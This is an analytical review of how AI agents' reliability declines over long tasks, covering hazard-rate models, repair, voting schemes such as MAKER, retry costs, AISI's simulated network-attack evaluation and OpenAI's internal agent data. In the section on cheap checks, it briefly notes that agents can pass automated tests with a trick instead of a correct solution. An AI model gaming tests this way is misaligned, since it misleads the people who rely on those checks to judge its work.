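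Mittal also reports that the hazard rises during a run. Across long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. But Mittal adds that models rarely recover from an error, which could explain the fall by itself. If a wrong balance makes every later balance wrong, accuracy per step declines even with a constant hazard, because more and more runs have already failed. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through. A constant hazard would produce the same average if runs were long enough that only about one in eight succeeded. These figures are therefore compatible with either a rising or a constant hazard.

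### Why the task changes the rate

How quickly success rates fell depended almost as much on the task as on the model. Among the three tasks without tools, success rates fell most slowly when models had to follow one variable through a list of assignments, most of them irrelevant. They fell faster when models had to keep several account balances and report one at the end, and fastest when models had to apply a series of edits to a short string.

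Mittal's explanation for the last result is that one misapplied edit ruins every later step. In the other two tasks, some errors seem not to affect the answer. A model can misread an assignment to an irrelevant variable and still give the right value for the relevant one, or get one account wrong and still answer correctly if the question is about another. A 32-step task of this kind has fewer than 32 steps that can ruin the answer, so the measured failure rate per step is lower even if the model errs equally often.

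Pooling the results is misleading because the rates differ so much. Most of the individual curves favoured a constant rate, but in the pooled results for these three tasks, each doubling of length reduced the odds of success by about 36%. That corresponds to a slope of about 0.63 on METR's log-logistic curve, which would normally suggest a falling hazard. Mixing tasks and models with different error rates can flatten the combined curve, as it can in METR's data.

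The same mixing probably explains an inconsistency in Mittal's forecasts. The paper gives an average reliability of 61% per step and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, but an agent that was 61% reliable at every step would complete only about 2% of them (0.61⁸). The 42% figure could be right as an average over model-task pairs with very different reliabilities, because the near-perfect pairs raise the average.

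Mittal also varied how much text the models had to read. With a shortened history, success fell faster as steps were added than in the ordinary condition, and each doubling of the number of steps halved the odds of success. Putting all the steps into one prompt lowered success overall, but success fell about as steeply with added steps as in the ordinary condition. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the amount of text.

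Hiding old turns helped in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, where a model needed only the latest total to continue a running sum. Mittal's shortened history, by contrast, apparently removed earlier work that the models were still using. Whether a shorter history helps depends on whether it removes mainly old errors or mainly useful information.

### When success falls faster

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found no exponential decline. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, without tools, on three repetitive tasks: replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, adding two long whole numbers, and multiplying strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum mechanics that combine according to a short table of rules. An answer counted as correct only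 if every position in it was right.

The researchers measured success at many lengths, usually with 100 problems at each, and obtained 19 curves, each for a different combination of model and task version. A constant error rate fitted all of them badly. Success stayed high for short strings and then collapsed around a length that ranged from 7 to 344 positions across the curves.

The collapse is sharper than the constant-hazard model predicts. Under a constant hazard, success falls from 80% to 20% over a range of lengths equal to twice T50. Hou and colleagues measured ranges between 0.61 and 1.55 times T50. An equally sharp Weibull curve would have a κ between about 1.3 and 3.1, well above the 0.6 to 0.9 that Hamilton found in METR's pooled data.

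Hou and colleagues summarise their results with a formula in which the error rate per position grows with the length of the task:

S(N) = e^(−β₀ × N × α^(N−1))

Here N is the number of positions, β₀ is the basic error rate, and α is the factor by which the rate grows with each additional position. If α = 1, the curve is exponential. Values slightly above 1 make a large difference. With a β₀ of 0.1% and an α of 1.02, success is 88% at 50 positions, 49% at 100 and almost zero at 200. With α = 1, it would still be 82% at 200. This formula doesn't fit the data better than other steep curves do, and a Weibull curve fitted best in 14 of the 19 cases.

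The error rate can be higher in longer tasks without rising during a task. The models in this experiment saw the whole problem before they began, so a 200-letter string may be harder to track than a 100-letter string from the first letter. The hazard would then be constant within each task but higher in the longer one. Hou and colleagues suggest that errors at one position affect others, but they fitted success against total length, not accuracy against position, so their curves can't distinguish the two explanations. They also put ten problems into each prompt, so each position added to a problem lengthened the reply by ten positions.

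Their experiment with dividing the work is more informative. Under a constant hazard, cutting a task into pieces leaves the chance of completing it unchanged. Hou and colleagues cut the Pauli strings into two or three pieces, gave the model each piece separately and had it combine the results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, T50 rose from about 80 positions to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, T50 rose from 39 to 71 and 77, but only when the researchers ignored errors in the overall sign or phase of the result. When those errors counted, Flash, the weaker model, lost much of the benefit because it made mistakes combining the pieces.

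A constant error rate does not easily explain the gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gain shows that the model makes more mistakes per position when it handles a long string in one go, and that starting afresh lowers the rate. This holds whether the rate rises during the answer or is higher from the start.

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) shows that length was still a problem for leading models in July 2026, even when they only had to copy a string of binary digits or convert a list. Every model's accuracy fell as the input grew. Accuracy also fell at a fixed length when the string contained more repeated passages, presumably because the model could more easily lose its place. The risk of error therefore depends on the string's content and isn't the same for every symbol.

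### Current models on longer machines

The most recent of these experiments, *ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), had models write programs that simulate chain-reaction machines in Blender, a 3D graphics application. For example, a ball could roll down a ramp and knock over dominoes, which tip a seesaw. In one set of tasks, the models had to reproduce machines with 4 to 13 stages from visual references. Claude Opus 5.5 scored each stage from 0 to 10, according to how its parts moved and whether it set off the next stage.

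GPT-6 Astra averaged 5.25 using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 4.08 using Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code. Without a coding agent, the two models averaged 2.47 and 1.84, even after Peng and colleagues repaired programs that didn't run.

Scores fell as the machines got longer. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and Astra without a coding agent scored roughly a fifth as high on 13-stage machines as on short ones. Fable 5.1 without a coding agent dropped sharply at around five stages. Astra in Codex CLI declined least.

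These results can't be converted to a hazard because they are average quality scores, not success rates. The average could fall even with a constant hazard, because if one stage fails to set off the next, all the later stages may score badly, and longer machines have more later stages. But this can explain only part of the decline. If every stage had the same chance of failing and a failure stopped everything after it, the average over 13 stages would be at least 4/13, or 31%, of the average over four. The average fell to a fifth, which suggests that the early stages of long machines were also worse, perhaps because the model had to fit more parts into the same space.

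That inference is tentative because the suite probably contains only about ten machines of each length, and another language model awarded the scores. The results suggest that current models still have trouble with longer versions of similar work, and that using a coding agent that can run and revise its program changes the result considerably.

### From artificial tasks to real work

Across these experiments, a constant hazard rate describes weaker models better than stronger ones. Weak models make mistakes from the first few steps, so their success rate declines steadily. In most of Hou and colleagues' curves and on Mittal's tool task, stronger models are nearly perfect on short tasks but fail abruptly as tasks get longer. Zhao's estimates from repeated runs also suggest a rising hazard in leading agents. This may be because better models have eliminated most random slips, so their remaining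 failures are caused by length itself, such as having too much to keep track of.

If the hazard rises as a task goes on, agents are more reliable on short tasks than a constant hazard implies. With a κ of 2, T99 would be 12% of T50 instead of 1.4%. But the steps in these tasks are almost identical, which makes a sharp drop in success more likely. The same agent's success rate could still decline gradually when averaged over real tasks of unequal difficulty.

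There are other reasons not to apply the measured rates to real work. An agent with access to Python would add up 2,000 numbers with one short command, which would remove the sequence of risky steps. Sinha and colleagues regard better performance on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Real tasks offer many possible actions and often several correct plans. *Staying on Task* (2026), which uses another artificial test, lists planning, choosing tools, recovery and working with users among the things it leaves out. Some versions of its test also score items by position, so one omitted item makes every later item count as wrong.

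*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) generates command-line tasks in segments and verifies them by running the reference solution. Each segment has a check that is meant to fail if the segment's key step is missing, which guards against tasks that are long only because they contain unnecessary work.

The steps of real work also differ in difficulty. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 280 chains of 20 coding requests each. On average, they completed 51% of the chains. If the requests were equally hard and the hazard were constant, that would imply 96.7% reliability per request, and a model given eight attempts at a chain would complete it at least once 99.7% of the time. The models actually did so 71% of the time. All ten models failed the same 16% of the chains on the first attempt, and all ten completed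 another 16%. The paper concludes that the difficulty lies in particular requests. On such work, the length of a chain matters mainly because a longer chain is more likely to contain one of those requests.

Repair makes the largest difference. Sinha and colleagues count a run as failed after one wrong total, even if the model later corrects it, but agents at work often recover from their errors. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered unaided from 56.8% of later ones, and from 76% if the later error was of the same type. This is the reverse of self-conditioning, because correcting one mistake seems to help an agent correct the next, at least when the two are alike.

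*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) goes further and argues that agents fail on long tasks mainly because they don't notice their first serious mistake and so can't undo it, rather than because they make mistakes often. A running sum that ends at the first wrong total can't test that claim, because it measures how often models make mistakes but not whether they find them.

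## Checking, voting and repair

A mistake doesn't have to ruin a task. Suppose an agent gets a share ε of its steps wrong but repairs a share r of those errors in time. Its fatal error rate is then ε(1 − r), and

T50 ≈ 0.693 / (ε(1 − r))

With an error rate of 1% and no repair, T50 is 69 steps. If the agent repairs 90% of its errors, T50 rises to 693 steps, and at 99% to 6,931. Going from 90% to 95% repair doubles T50, just as halving ε does. If the 56.8% recovery rate in *When to Intervene?* applied to all errors, T50 would be 2.3 times as long as without repair.

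Repair at a steady rate lowers the hazard but leaves it constant, so the success curve is still exponential. The curve depends only on ε(1 − r), the rate of unrepaired errors per step. An agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong and repairs nine errors in ten therefore has the same curve as one that gets 0.1% wrong and repairs none. Ord took the exponential shape as indirect evidence that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes, but the shape alone can't distinguish these two agents. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the runs or plant errors and check whether the agent repairs them.

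### Errors that stay repairable for a while

The formula treats each error as either repaired at once or fatal. The two-state model that Miranda proposes to test allows for delay. At each step, an agent that is on track goes off track with probability ε, and an agent that is off track gets back with probability ρ. Its chance of being on track after n steps is

ρ/(ρ + ε) + ε/(ρ + ε) × (1 − ρ − ε)ⁿ

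With ε at 1% and ρ at 10%, this falls from 100% to about 91% within 40 steps and then stays there. Miranda's test would also include a baseline in which success doesn't depend on length. Because the two-state curve soon levels off, it would be hard to distinguish from that baseline using long outputs alone.

METR's success curves keep falling on long tasks, so agents must also make errors they never repair or meet obstacles they can't get past. A third state, permanent failure, can represent both. Suppose that at each step off track the agent has a 9% chance of getting back and a 1% chance of doing something irreversible, such as submitting the wrong result. It then repairs nine errors in ten, and its hazard soon settles at about 0.09% per step, close to the 0.1% that ε(1 − r) gives. The success rate again declines exponentially, even though the agent repairs most of its errors.

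*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) extends this approach to many states. It models a run as an absorbing Markov chain, in which the agent moves between states such as planning, calling a tool, reading an error message and retrying, until it enters success or failure, which it can't leave. The chance of each move depends only on the current state. Tran-Truong and Le's program sorts the steps of recorded runs into states and counts the moves between them. If Q is the table of probabilities for moves among the working states, the matrix (I − Q)⁻¹ gives the expected number of visits to each state before the run ends. The overall success rate is the sum, over all working states, of the expected visits to a state times the chance of moving directly from it to success.

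A developer could use such a chain to estimate the effect of a local change before rerunning a benchmark. For example, a fallback tool might send failed calls back to planning. The tool's value is approximately the number of times the agent reaches a failed call, multiplied by how much the tool improves the agent's chance of success from there.

The chain assumes that the probabilities stay the same throughout a run, which would be wrong for an agent that becomes less reliable as its context fills up. Tran-Truong and Le therefore include two checks on the fit. In 15 simulated datasets where the next move also depended on the previous state, the check on the order of moves detected this dependence every time, and the check on finishing times never did. On simulated runs not used for fitting, the fitted chains predicted the chance of success within a given number of steps to within 5.3 percentage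 points. Tran-Truong and Le generated those runs from chains of the kind they were fitting, so the result shows that the program can recover such a chain where one exists, but not whether real agents behave like one.

### Voting on each step

Even when nobody can recognise an error directly, one can ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) sample answers to a step until one leads every other by a fixed margin of m votes.

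Suppose each vote goes to the right answer with probability p and otherwise to a single wrong one. Swapping the right and wrong votes turns every sequence that ends with the wrong answer m votes ahead into one that ends with the right answer m votes ahead. The swapped sequence has m more right votes and m fewer wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵐ times as likely as the original. The odds of choosing correctly are therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵐ to one. If p is 99%, the odds are 99 to one for a single vote, about 9,800 to one for a margin of two and about 970,000 to one for a margin of three.

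| Margin m | Error rate per step after voting | T50 in steps | Chance of completing a million steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 69 | almost 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 6,800 | almost 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 670,000 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 67 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Each extra vote of margin adds about one call per step and multiplies T50 by about 99. Getting the same gain from a better model would require halving its error rate more than six times. The hazard is still constant after voting, but much lower.

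The margin needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the number of votes per step rises slowly as tasks get longer. The margin depends much more on p, the chance that the model gets a step right. For a 95% chance of completing a million steps, a model that is right 99% of the time needs a margin of four, at 90% it needs eight, and at 60% it needs 42, which takes about 210 votes per step. If the model is right less than half the time and always makes the same mistake, a larger margin makes the wrong choice more likely to win.

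### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. When earlier researchers asked leading models for the whole list of moves, the models could usually solve the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate dropped sharply to zero with more.

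MAKER calls the model separately for each move. Each prompt contains the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next prompt. MAKER samples several answers for each move and accepts one when it leads every alternative by three votes. It discards any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because these are signs of faulty reasoning. Around 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter ones.

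MAKER solved the puzzle without a wrong move using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. This took at least 3.1 million calls to the model. Voting settled most moves within three rounds. After that, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, although one move took 18 rounds.

Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by projecting what the whole run would cost with each candidate, based on its price, answer length and error rate. They estimated that GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. Its error rate per move was comparable to those of more advanced reasoning models, some of which cost so much per token that they would have been more expensive even if they had never made an error.

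One flawless run gives only a rough estimate of the error rate after voting, since an agent with a T50 of about 240,000 moves would have a 5% chance of such a run. The preliminary tests are more informative about the hazard, because the error rate per move before voting stayed roughly constant as the number of disks increased. Dividing the task into calls that each start from a short prompt removes two of the possible causes of a rising hazard: a context that fills up and a long record of the model's own mistakes.

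Small pieces also reduce the number of samples that voting needs, because votes count together only if the answers match exactly. When p is 99%, almost every one-move answer is a useful vote. MAKER would need about 2.7 samples per useful vote if each answer contained 100 moves, and about 23,000 if each contained 1,000.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. A short program can solve it, and the prompt supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge both points and say they wanted to test execution separately from planning. MAKER can be used on other tasks only if someone knows how to divide them and the right answer at each step is more likely than any particular wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues have also tried a version in which agents propose ways to divide a problem and vote on them, and they call its early results on multiplying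 large numbers promising.

### When the votes share a mistake

Sinha and colleagues had much less success with voting. In their test, majority voting only marginally increased how many numbers a model could add up in one turn, although they call this evidence preliminary. They applied voting to the result of a whole batch of steps, whereas MAKER applies it to every move.

That difference alone may not explain the result. If a model's errors were independent, its wrong totals would be scattered over many numbers, and the correct total could win the vote even if only a quarter of the samples reached it. The weak effect suggests that the samples often shared an error, or that the correct total was no longer the most common answer.

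Shared errors limit what voting can achieve. Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong on average. If the errors are random, voting with a margin of four raises T50 from 69 steps to 67 million. But if the model always gives the same wrong answer on 1% of steps and is always right on the rest, T50 stays at 69 steps, however many votes it casts. In general, T50 is at most about 0.693 divided by the share of steps on which the most common answer is wrong. For an even chance of completing a million steps, that share has to be below about seven in ten million.

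Such steps are hard to find in a pilot study. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 random moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. If it had always failed on one move in 20,000, the pilot would have missed the problem 61% of the time, while the full puzzle would have contained about 52 such moves. In the full run, they found more moves where the first two votes were both wrong than independent errors would produce. Discarding long and badly formatted answers removed some of these cases. Where this isn't enough, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes.

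The same problem affects repeated attempts at a whole task. Tran-Truong and Le prove that if attempts share some hidden condition, such as the difficulty of the task, the chance that at least one succeeds is never higher than it would be if they were independent, and the chance that all succeed is never lower. With a 50% average success rate, eight independent attempts would succeed at least once 99.6% of the time. If the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, at least one of the eight attempts succeeds on only 50% of tasks. Tran-Truong and Le recommend comparing the measured rate at which all attempts succeed with the rate expected under independence. On τ-bench, GPT-4o's measured rate was far higher than expected, which is clear evidence that its attempts were not independent.

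### The cost of starting again

If someone can recognise a correct result, an unreliable agent can keep trying until it produces one. Under a constant hazard, a task x half-lives long takes 2ˣ attempts on average if the attempts are independent, so a task ten half-lives long takes 1,024. If nobody notices a failure until the end of an attempt, these attempts add up to 10,240 half-lives of work. Stopping each attempt as soon as it fails would reduce the total to about 1,480 half-lives, still 148 times the length of the task.

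With a reliable check after each half-life, the agent has to redo only the failed segment instead of starting over. Each of the ten segments succeeds half the time, so it takes two attempts on average. The whole task therefore takes an average of 20 segment attempts, twice the work of a perfect run.

Checking more often reduces wasted work, but each check takes effort. If a check takes as much effort as a tenth of a half-life of work, the best spacing between checks is about a third of a half-life, and the total effort, including checks, is equivalent to about 16 half-lives of work. If a check takes as much effort as a full half-life of work, the best spacing is about 0.8 half-lives and the total rises to 39.

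The checks also have to be accurate. Suppose the agent redoes every segment that fails the check, but the check passes 10% of bad segments. With one check per half-life, all ten accepted segments are sound only 39% of the time. If the check passes only 1% of bad segments, the figure is 91%. Running the less accurate check more often helps a little, but the success rate can't rise above 50%. Even catching 90% of errors the moment they occur is equivalent to repair with r = 90%, which makes the half-life ten times as long. The task is then one half-life long, so it succeeds half the time.

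Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, estimates the dollar cost of retrying. The base case assumes a half-life of five hours, 80 agent steps at $0.22 each per hour of human work, and a person who costs $150 an hour.

| Human time | Average attempts | Agent's cost per success | Person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.7 | $195 | $600 |
| 8 hours | 3.0 | $597 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | 9.2 | $3,286 | $2,400 |
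| 24 hours | 27.9 | $15,574 | $3,600 |
| 40 hours | 256 | $243,000 | $6,000 |

Stakenborg concludes that cheaper computing can do little to extend the range in which agents are worth using. Halving the price of a step halves the cost of a 40-hour task, but doubling the half-life from five hours to ten reduces the number of attempts from 256 to 16. The prices are illustrative, and the five-hour half-life is out of date. With METR's 12-hour T50 for Claude Opus 4.6, a constant hazard implies four attempts at a 24-hour task instead of 28.

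Stakenborg's estimate of the cost of divided tasks seems too high. Stakenborg finds that splitting a 24-hour task into four to eight pieces lowers the agent's cost from 4.3 times a person's to between one and two times. But a four-hour task costs $195 in the table, so six of them would cost about $1,170. Stakenborg describes the charge for each handover as 10% of a person's hourly rate, or $15. Five handovers bring the total to about $1,245, roughly a third of what the person would cost. The agent would cost at least as much as the person only if the losses at each handover were much larger than $15.

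On the other hand, the table includes too little for checking. Its figure for 28 attempts at a 24-hour task includes only about $130 for human review, but someone has to examine every attempt to find the one that worked. At Stakenborg's maximum of $90 per review, reviewing all 28 would cost about $2,500, or 70% of what it would cost to have a person do the task.

Even if computing is free, retrying can be uneconomical because each attempt has to be reviewed. If a review takes a fifth as long as doing the task, five reviews use up all the time the agent could save. Under a constant hazard, an agent needs five attempts on average when the task is 2.3 half-lives long. If a review takes only a hundredth as long as the task, the limit is 6.6 half-lives. If the work is instead checked after every half-life, each segment needs two reviews on average. When each review takes a fifth as long as doing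 the segment, reviewing takes 40% of the time a person would need to do the whole task, however long it is.

### Whether a fresh start makes things worse

A falling hazard seems to be a reason not to divide a task among agents. If an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, a new agent that takes over has to go through the riskier early period again. For example, with a within-task shape k of 0.7, one agent has a 16% chance of completing a task four times as long as T50. If four new agents each did a quarter of the task, the chance that all four would succeed is only 6%.

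This comparison leaves out the main benefit of dividing the task, which is that someone can check each piece and redo only those that fail. The four pieces then take eight attempts on average, which is as much work as two attempts at the whole task. A single agent that restarted the whole task after each failure would need about six. Dividing the task therefore takes about a third of the work even with this falling hazard, as long as the checks are reliable and add little work. Without such checks, using a new agent for each piece would indeed do worse.

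METR's pooled results can't show that replacing an agent partway through a task is harmful, because the pooled hazard can fall even when the hazard within each task is constant. In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, with half-lives of 16 hours and one hour, an agent that has survived for eight hours is almost certainly working on an easy task. A new agent taking over that task would have the same chance of completing the next eight hours, about 70%. The pooled curve gives only 36%, but that figure is for a new eight-hour task that could be easy or hard. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs found no clear case of a hazard that falls within tasks.

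A new agent would do worse if the first one had learned something it didn't pass on, such as why an obvious repair fails. Good notes can preserve some of this knowledge, and Stakenborg counts what they leave out as one of the drawbacks of dividing a task. Repetitive work involves little such knowledge, which may be why Hou and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle longer strings when it worked on them in pieces.

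### Which tasks allow a cheap check

Checking is easiest when it takes much less work than finding the answer. For example, the software for the Lean proof language can automatically reject an invalid step, and the model can then go back and try another. But a valid step doesn't necessarily bring the proof closer to completion, so the model can still use up its whole budget on dead ends.

Stakenborg suggests that automated tests effectively shorten a coding task by checking the work along the way, and that this helps explain why coding agents work so well. But tests cover only the cases their writers anticipated, and an agent can sometimes pass them with a trick instead of a correct solution. More attempts give it more chances to find either one.

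Stakenborg considers some tasks hard to divide, including architectural decisions, strategic plans and original research. These tasks are often hard to check, too. To judge a research plan, a reviewer may have to repeat much of the reasoning behind it, and a poor software design may cause no trouble until months of work depend on it. Asking another model to review the work takes less effort, but if that model tends to make the same mistakes as the first, its approval adds little evidence that the work is correct.

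Some actions are easy to check but impossible to undo, so the check has to come before the action. An agent that pays the wrong supplier or deletes the only copy of a file may discover the mistake a second later, but retrying won't help.

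## Agents at work on long tasks

A hazard rate is hard to measure outside benchmarks because the time a human would need for a task is usually a guess, people step in when a run goes badly, and the tasks are not chosen at random. The available evidence includes a controlled exercise with ten attempts per model, one company's records of its researchers' agents, and an engineer's account of a single large project.

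### A 32-step network exercise

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which a model has to complete a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI gives the model instructions, access to the network and a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, then lets it work autonomously. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

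If all steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, these results would imply per-step reliability of 96.3% for the first version of Mythos Preview and 98.4% for the second. The half-lives in human time would be about 11.5 and 27 hours, respectively. With only ten attempts, the uncertainty is large. Three completions out of ten are compatible with a true completion rate from 7% to 65%, or per-step reliability from 92% to 98.7%.

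The average number of steps completed gives a rough test of whether reliability was the same at every step. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, but a constant 96.3% reliability per step would give an average of about 18. Its seven unsuccessful attempts averaged nearly 18 steps, compared with the 12 expected at a constant rate. If the rate were constant, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6's results differ from the prediction in the same direction. It averaged 16 steps, which implies a constant rate of 95.3% per step. At that rate, it should have completed about two of its ten attempts, but it completed none, which would happen by chance about 9% of the time. Both models seem to have handled the early steps more reliably than the late ones.

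The later steps may have been harder, or the models may have become less reliable as they went on. Some attempts may have run out of tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept getting further as its token budget grew, right up to the limit, so an attempt that ended there did not necessarily contain a fatal mistake. AISI's chart can't separate these explanations because it shows only the average and range of steps completed at each budget. A record of where and why each attempt stopped would help. For example, if most attempts ended at the same step, that step would be the likely cause.

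AISI's second exercise, which simulates an industrial site, did contain this kind of obstacle. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed the exercise because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

Results on AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks also suggest that success falls sharply at some greater length. AISI has six tasks that it expects to take people eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Under a constant hazard, even the better of its two results on the 20-hour exercise would imply only about 77% success on ten-hour tasks. But the shorter tasks test skills in isolation, while the exercise requires a model to combine them across many machines, so the two sets of results shouldn't be plotted on one success curve. AISI notes that its tasks are too short to show how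 sharply reliability would decline at greater lengths.

The completion rates apply only to weakly defended networks. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off security alerts carried no penalty. On a real network, detection could end an attempt that was otherwise going well.

### Research agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's records cover a much wider range of work. In September 2026, OpenAI described using an automated classifier to judge whether its researchers' agents had succeeded. It grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours.

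The company's November figures for success without help allow a simple check of the constant-hazard model. If the model holds, the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks should be roughly the square of the rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, because the midpoint of the longer range is twice that of the shorter one.

| Month in 2026 | Success at 2 to 4 hours | Constant-hazard prediction at 4 to 8 hours | OpenAI's estimate at 4 to 8 hours | Equivalent κ |
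|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 5% | 13% | 0.47 |
| October | 46% | 21% | 35% | 0.44 |

The success rate falls much more slowly than the model predicts, and more slowly than in METR's data, where κ was 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. The network exercise had the opposite result. A likely reason for the difference is that AISI repeated one task, while OpenAI pooled tasks of varying difficulty, which flattens the curve.

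Some kinds of work are harder for agents than others. OpenAI estimates that agents succeed without help on 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involve launching them and 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that serve its models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives OpenAI's rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some monitoring tasks may also look longer than they are, because a person could spend hours watching a training run, mostly waiting, while an agent would need to do only a few checks.

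### The 15-minute horizon

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam drew a more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's September chart. He read it as showing that agents succeeded without help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He put their T80 at about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and found similar results for July alone.

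In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimated a T80 of 16 minutes from OpenAI's newer data. He also derived a T80 of about nine minutes from a similar chart by Google. His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

Under a constant hazard, a T80 of 16 minutes would mean a half-life of about 50 minutes. Agents would then succeed on 8% of three-hour tasks and fewer than 1% of six-hour tasks, whereas OpenAI's October estimates for those ranges are 46% and 35%. A Weibull curve with a κ of about 0.5 roughly fits the 16-minute T80 and both OpenAI estimates. Its T50 is nearly two and a half hours, about nine times its T80.

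Task horizons also seem to have grown faster at lower success rates than at 80%. In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks of two to four hours. If the tasks were comparable, the length agents could handle at those success rates more than doubled in seven months, while T80, on Naam's reading, stayed close to 15 minutes. Under a constant-hazard model, a lower hazard would have lengthened every horizon by the same factor. The comparison is loose, though, because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports and Naam adjusted the later figure.

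Failures unrelated to task length could explain why T80 is so short, but they can't account for the whole curve. An agent with a half-life of three hours has a T80 of 58 minutes if length is the only source of failure, but 19 minutes if it also fails 14% of tasks of every length because the request was unclear or a tool was broken. OpenAI's two October figures would fit a constant hazard only if about 40% of tasks failed regardless of length, but agents were already completing 86% of the shortest ones.

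Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real research. METR's T80 for Mythos Preview was about three hours, 12 times the figure he read from OpenAI's chart. Part of this gap arises because METR's human testers are new to each project, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows the field may need as little as a tenth of their time. In November, he estimated gaps of 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google, which this difference alone would not explain. But he estimated those larger gaps by comparing company data with horizons he extrapolated from a general capability index, and METR hasn't measured horizons that long at 80% success.

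Naam's comparison is a good reason not to apply METR's T80 directly to work inside a company, but it is weaker evidence about long tasks. When the success curve is this flat, an agent with a 15-minute T80 could still complete a third of tasks that would take a person most of a working day.

### When a person steps in

An intervention hides the outcome that the constant-hazard model is supposed to predict. If a researcher corrects an agent after three hours and the task succeeds, nobody learns whether the agent would have recovered by itself. Medical statisticians have a similar problem when a patient leaves a trial early. They call the record censored, because they know the patient survived until then but not what happened afterwards.

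Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of six-hour tasks and has help on half of those successes. If every assisted run would have failed without help, the unaided success rate is 30%, which implies a half-life of 3.5 hours. If they would all have succeeded anyway, the rate is 60% and the half-life is 8.1 hours. The usual methods for censored data would assume that, without help, the assisted runs faced the same risk of failure as the others. That is unlikely, since people tend to step in when they see a run going wrong.

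The measured rate also depends on how closely people watch the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that two-thirds of its researchers ran at least four agents at once during peaks. Someone who supervises four agents probably interrupts each one less often. Some runs that would have succeeded with help then succeed without it, so the unaided success rate can rise even if the agents haven't improved.

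Work that appears finished can also contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct, according to TechRadar. If the classifier misses these mistakes more often on long tasks, which are harder to judge, the success curve will look flatter than it is.

Anthropic's internal data can't settle the matter because they describe Claude's role in tasks, not how long the tasks are. According to Naam, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the company's AI research and development tasks but completes none of them autonomously.

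### Porting Bun

The Bun project illustrates what agents can do when people and software check them constantly. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines of code and that the work took 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

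If each of them worked 2,000 hours, the project was a 6,000-hour task, which is 500 half-lives for an agent with a T50 of 12 hours. Under a constant hazard, one unaided attempt would have about a one in 10¹⁵⁰ chance of succeeding. The port's success doesn't refute the model, because the agents didn't do it in one unaided attempt.

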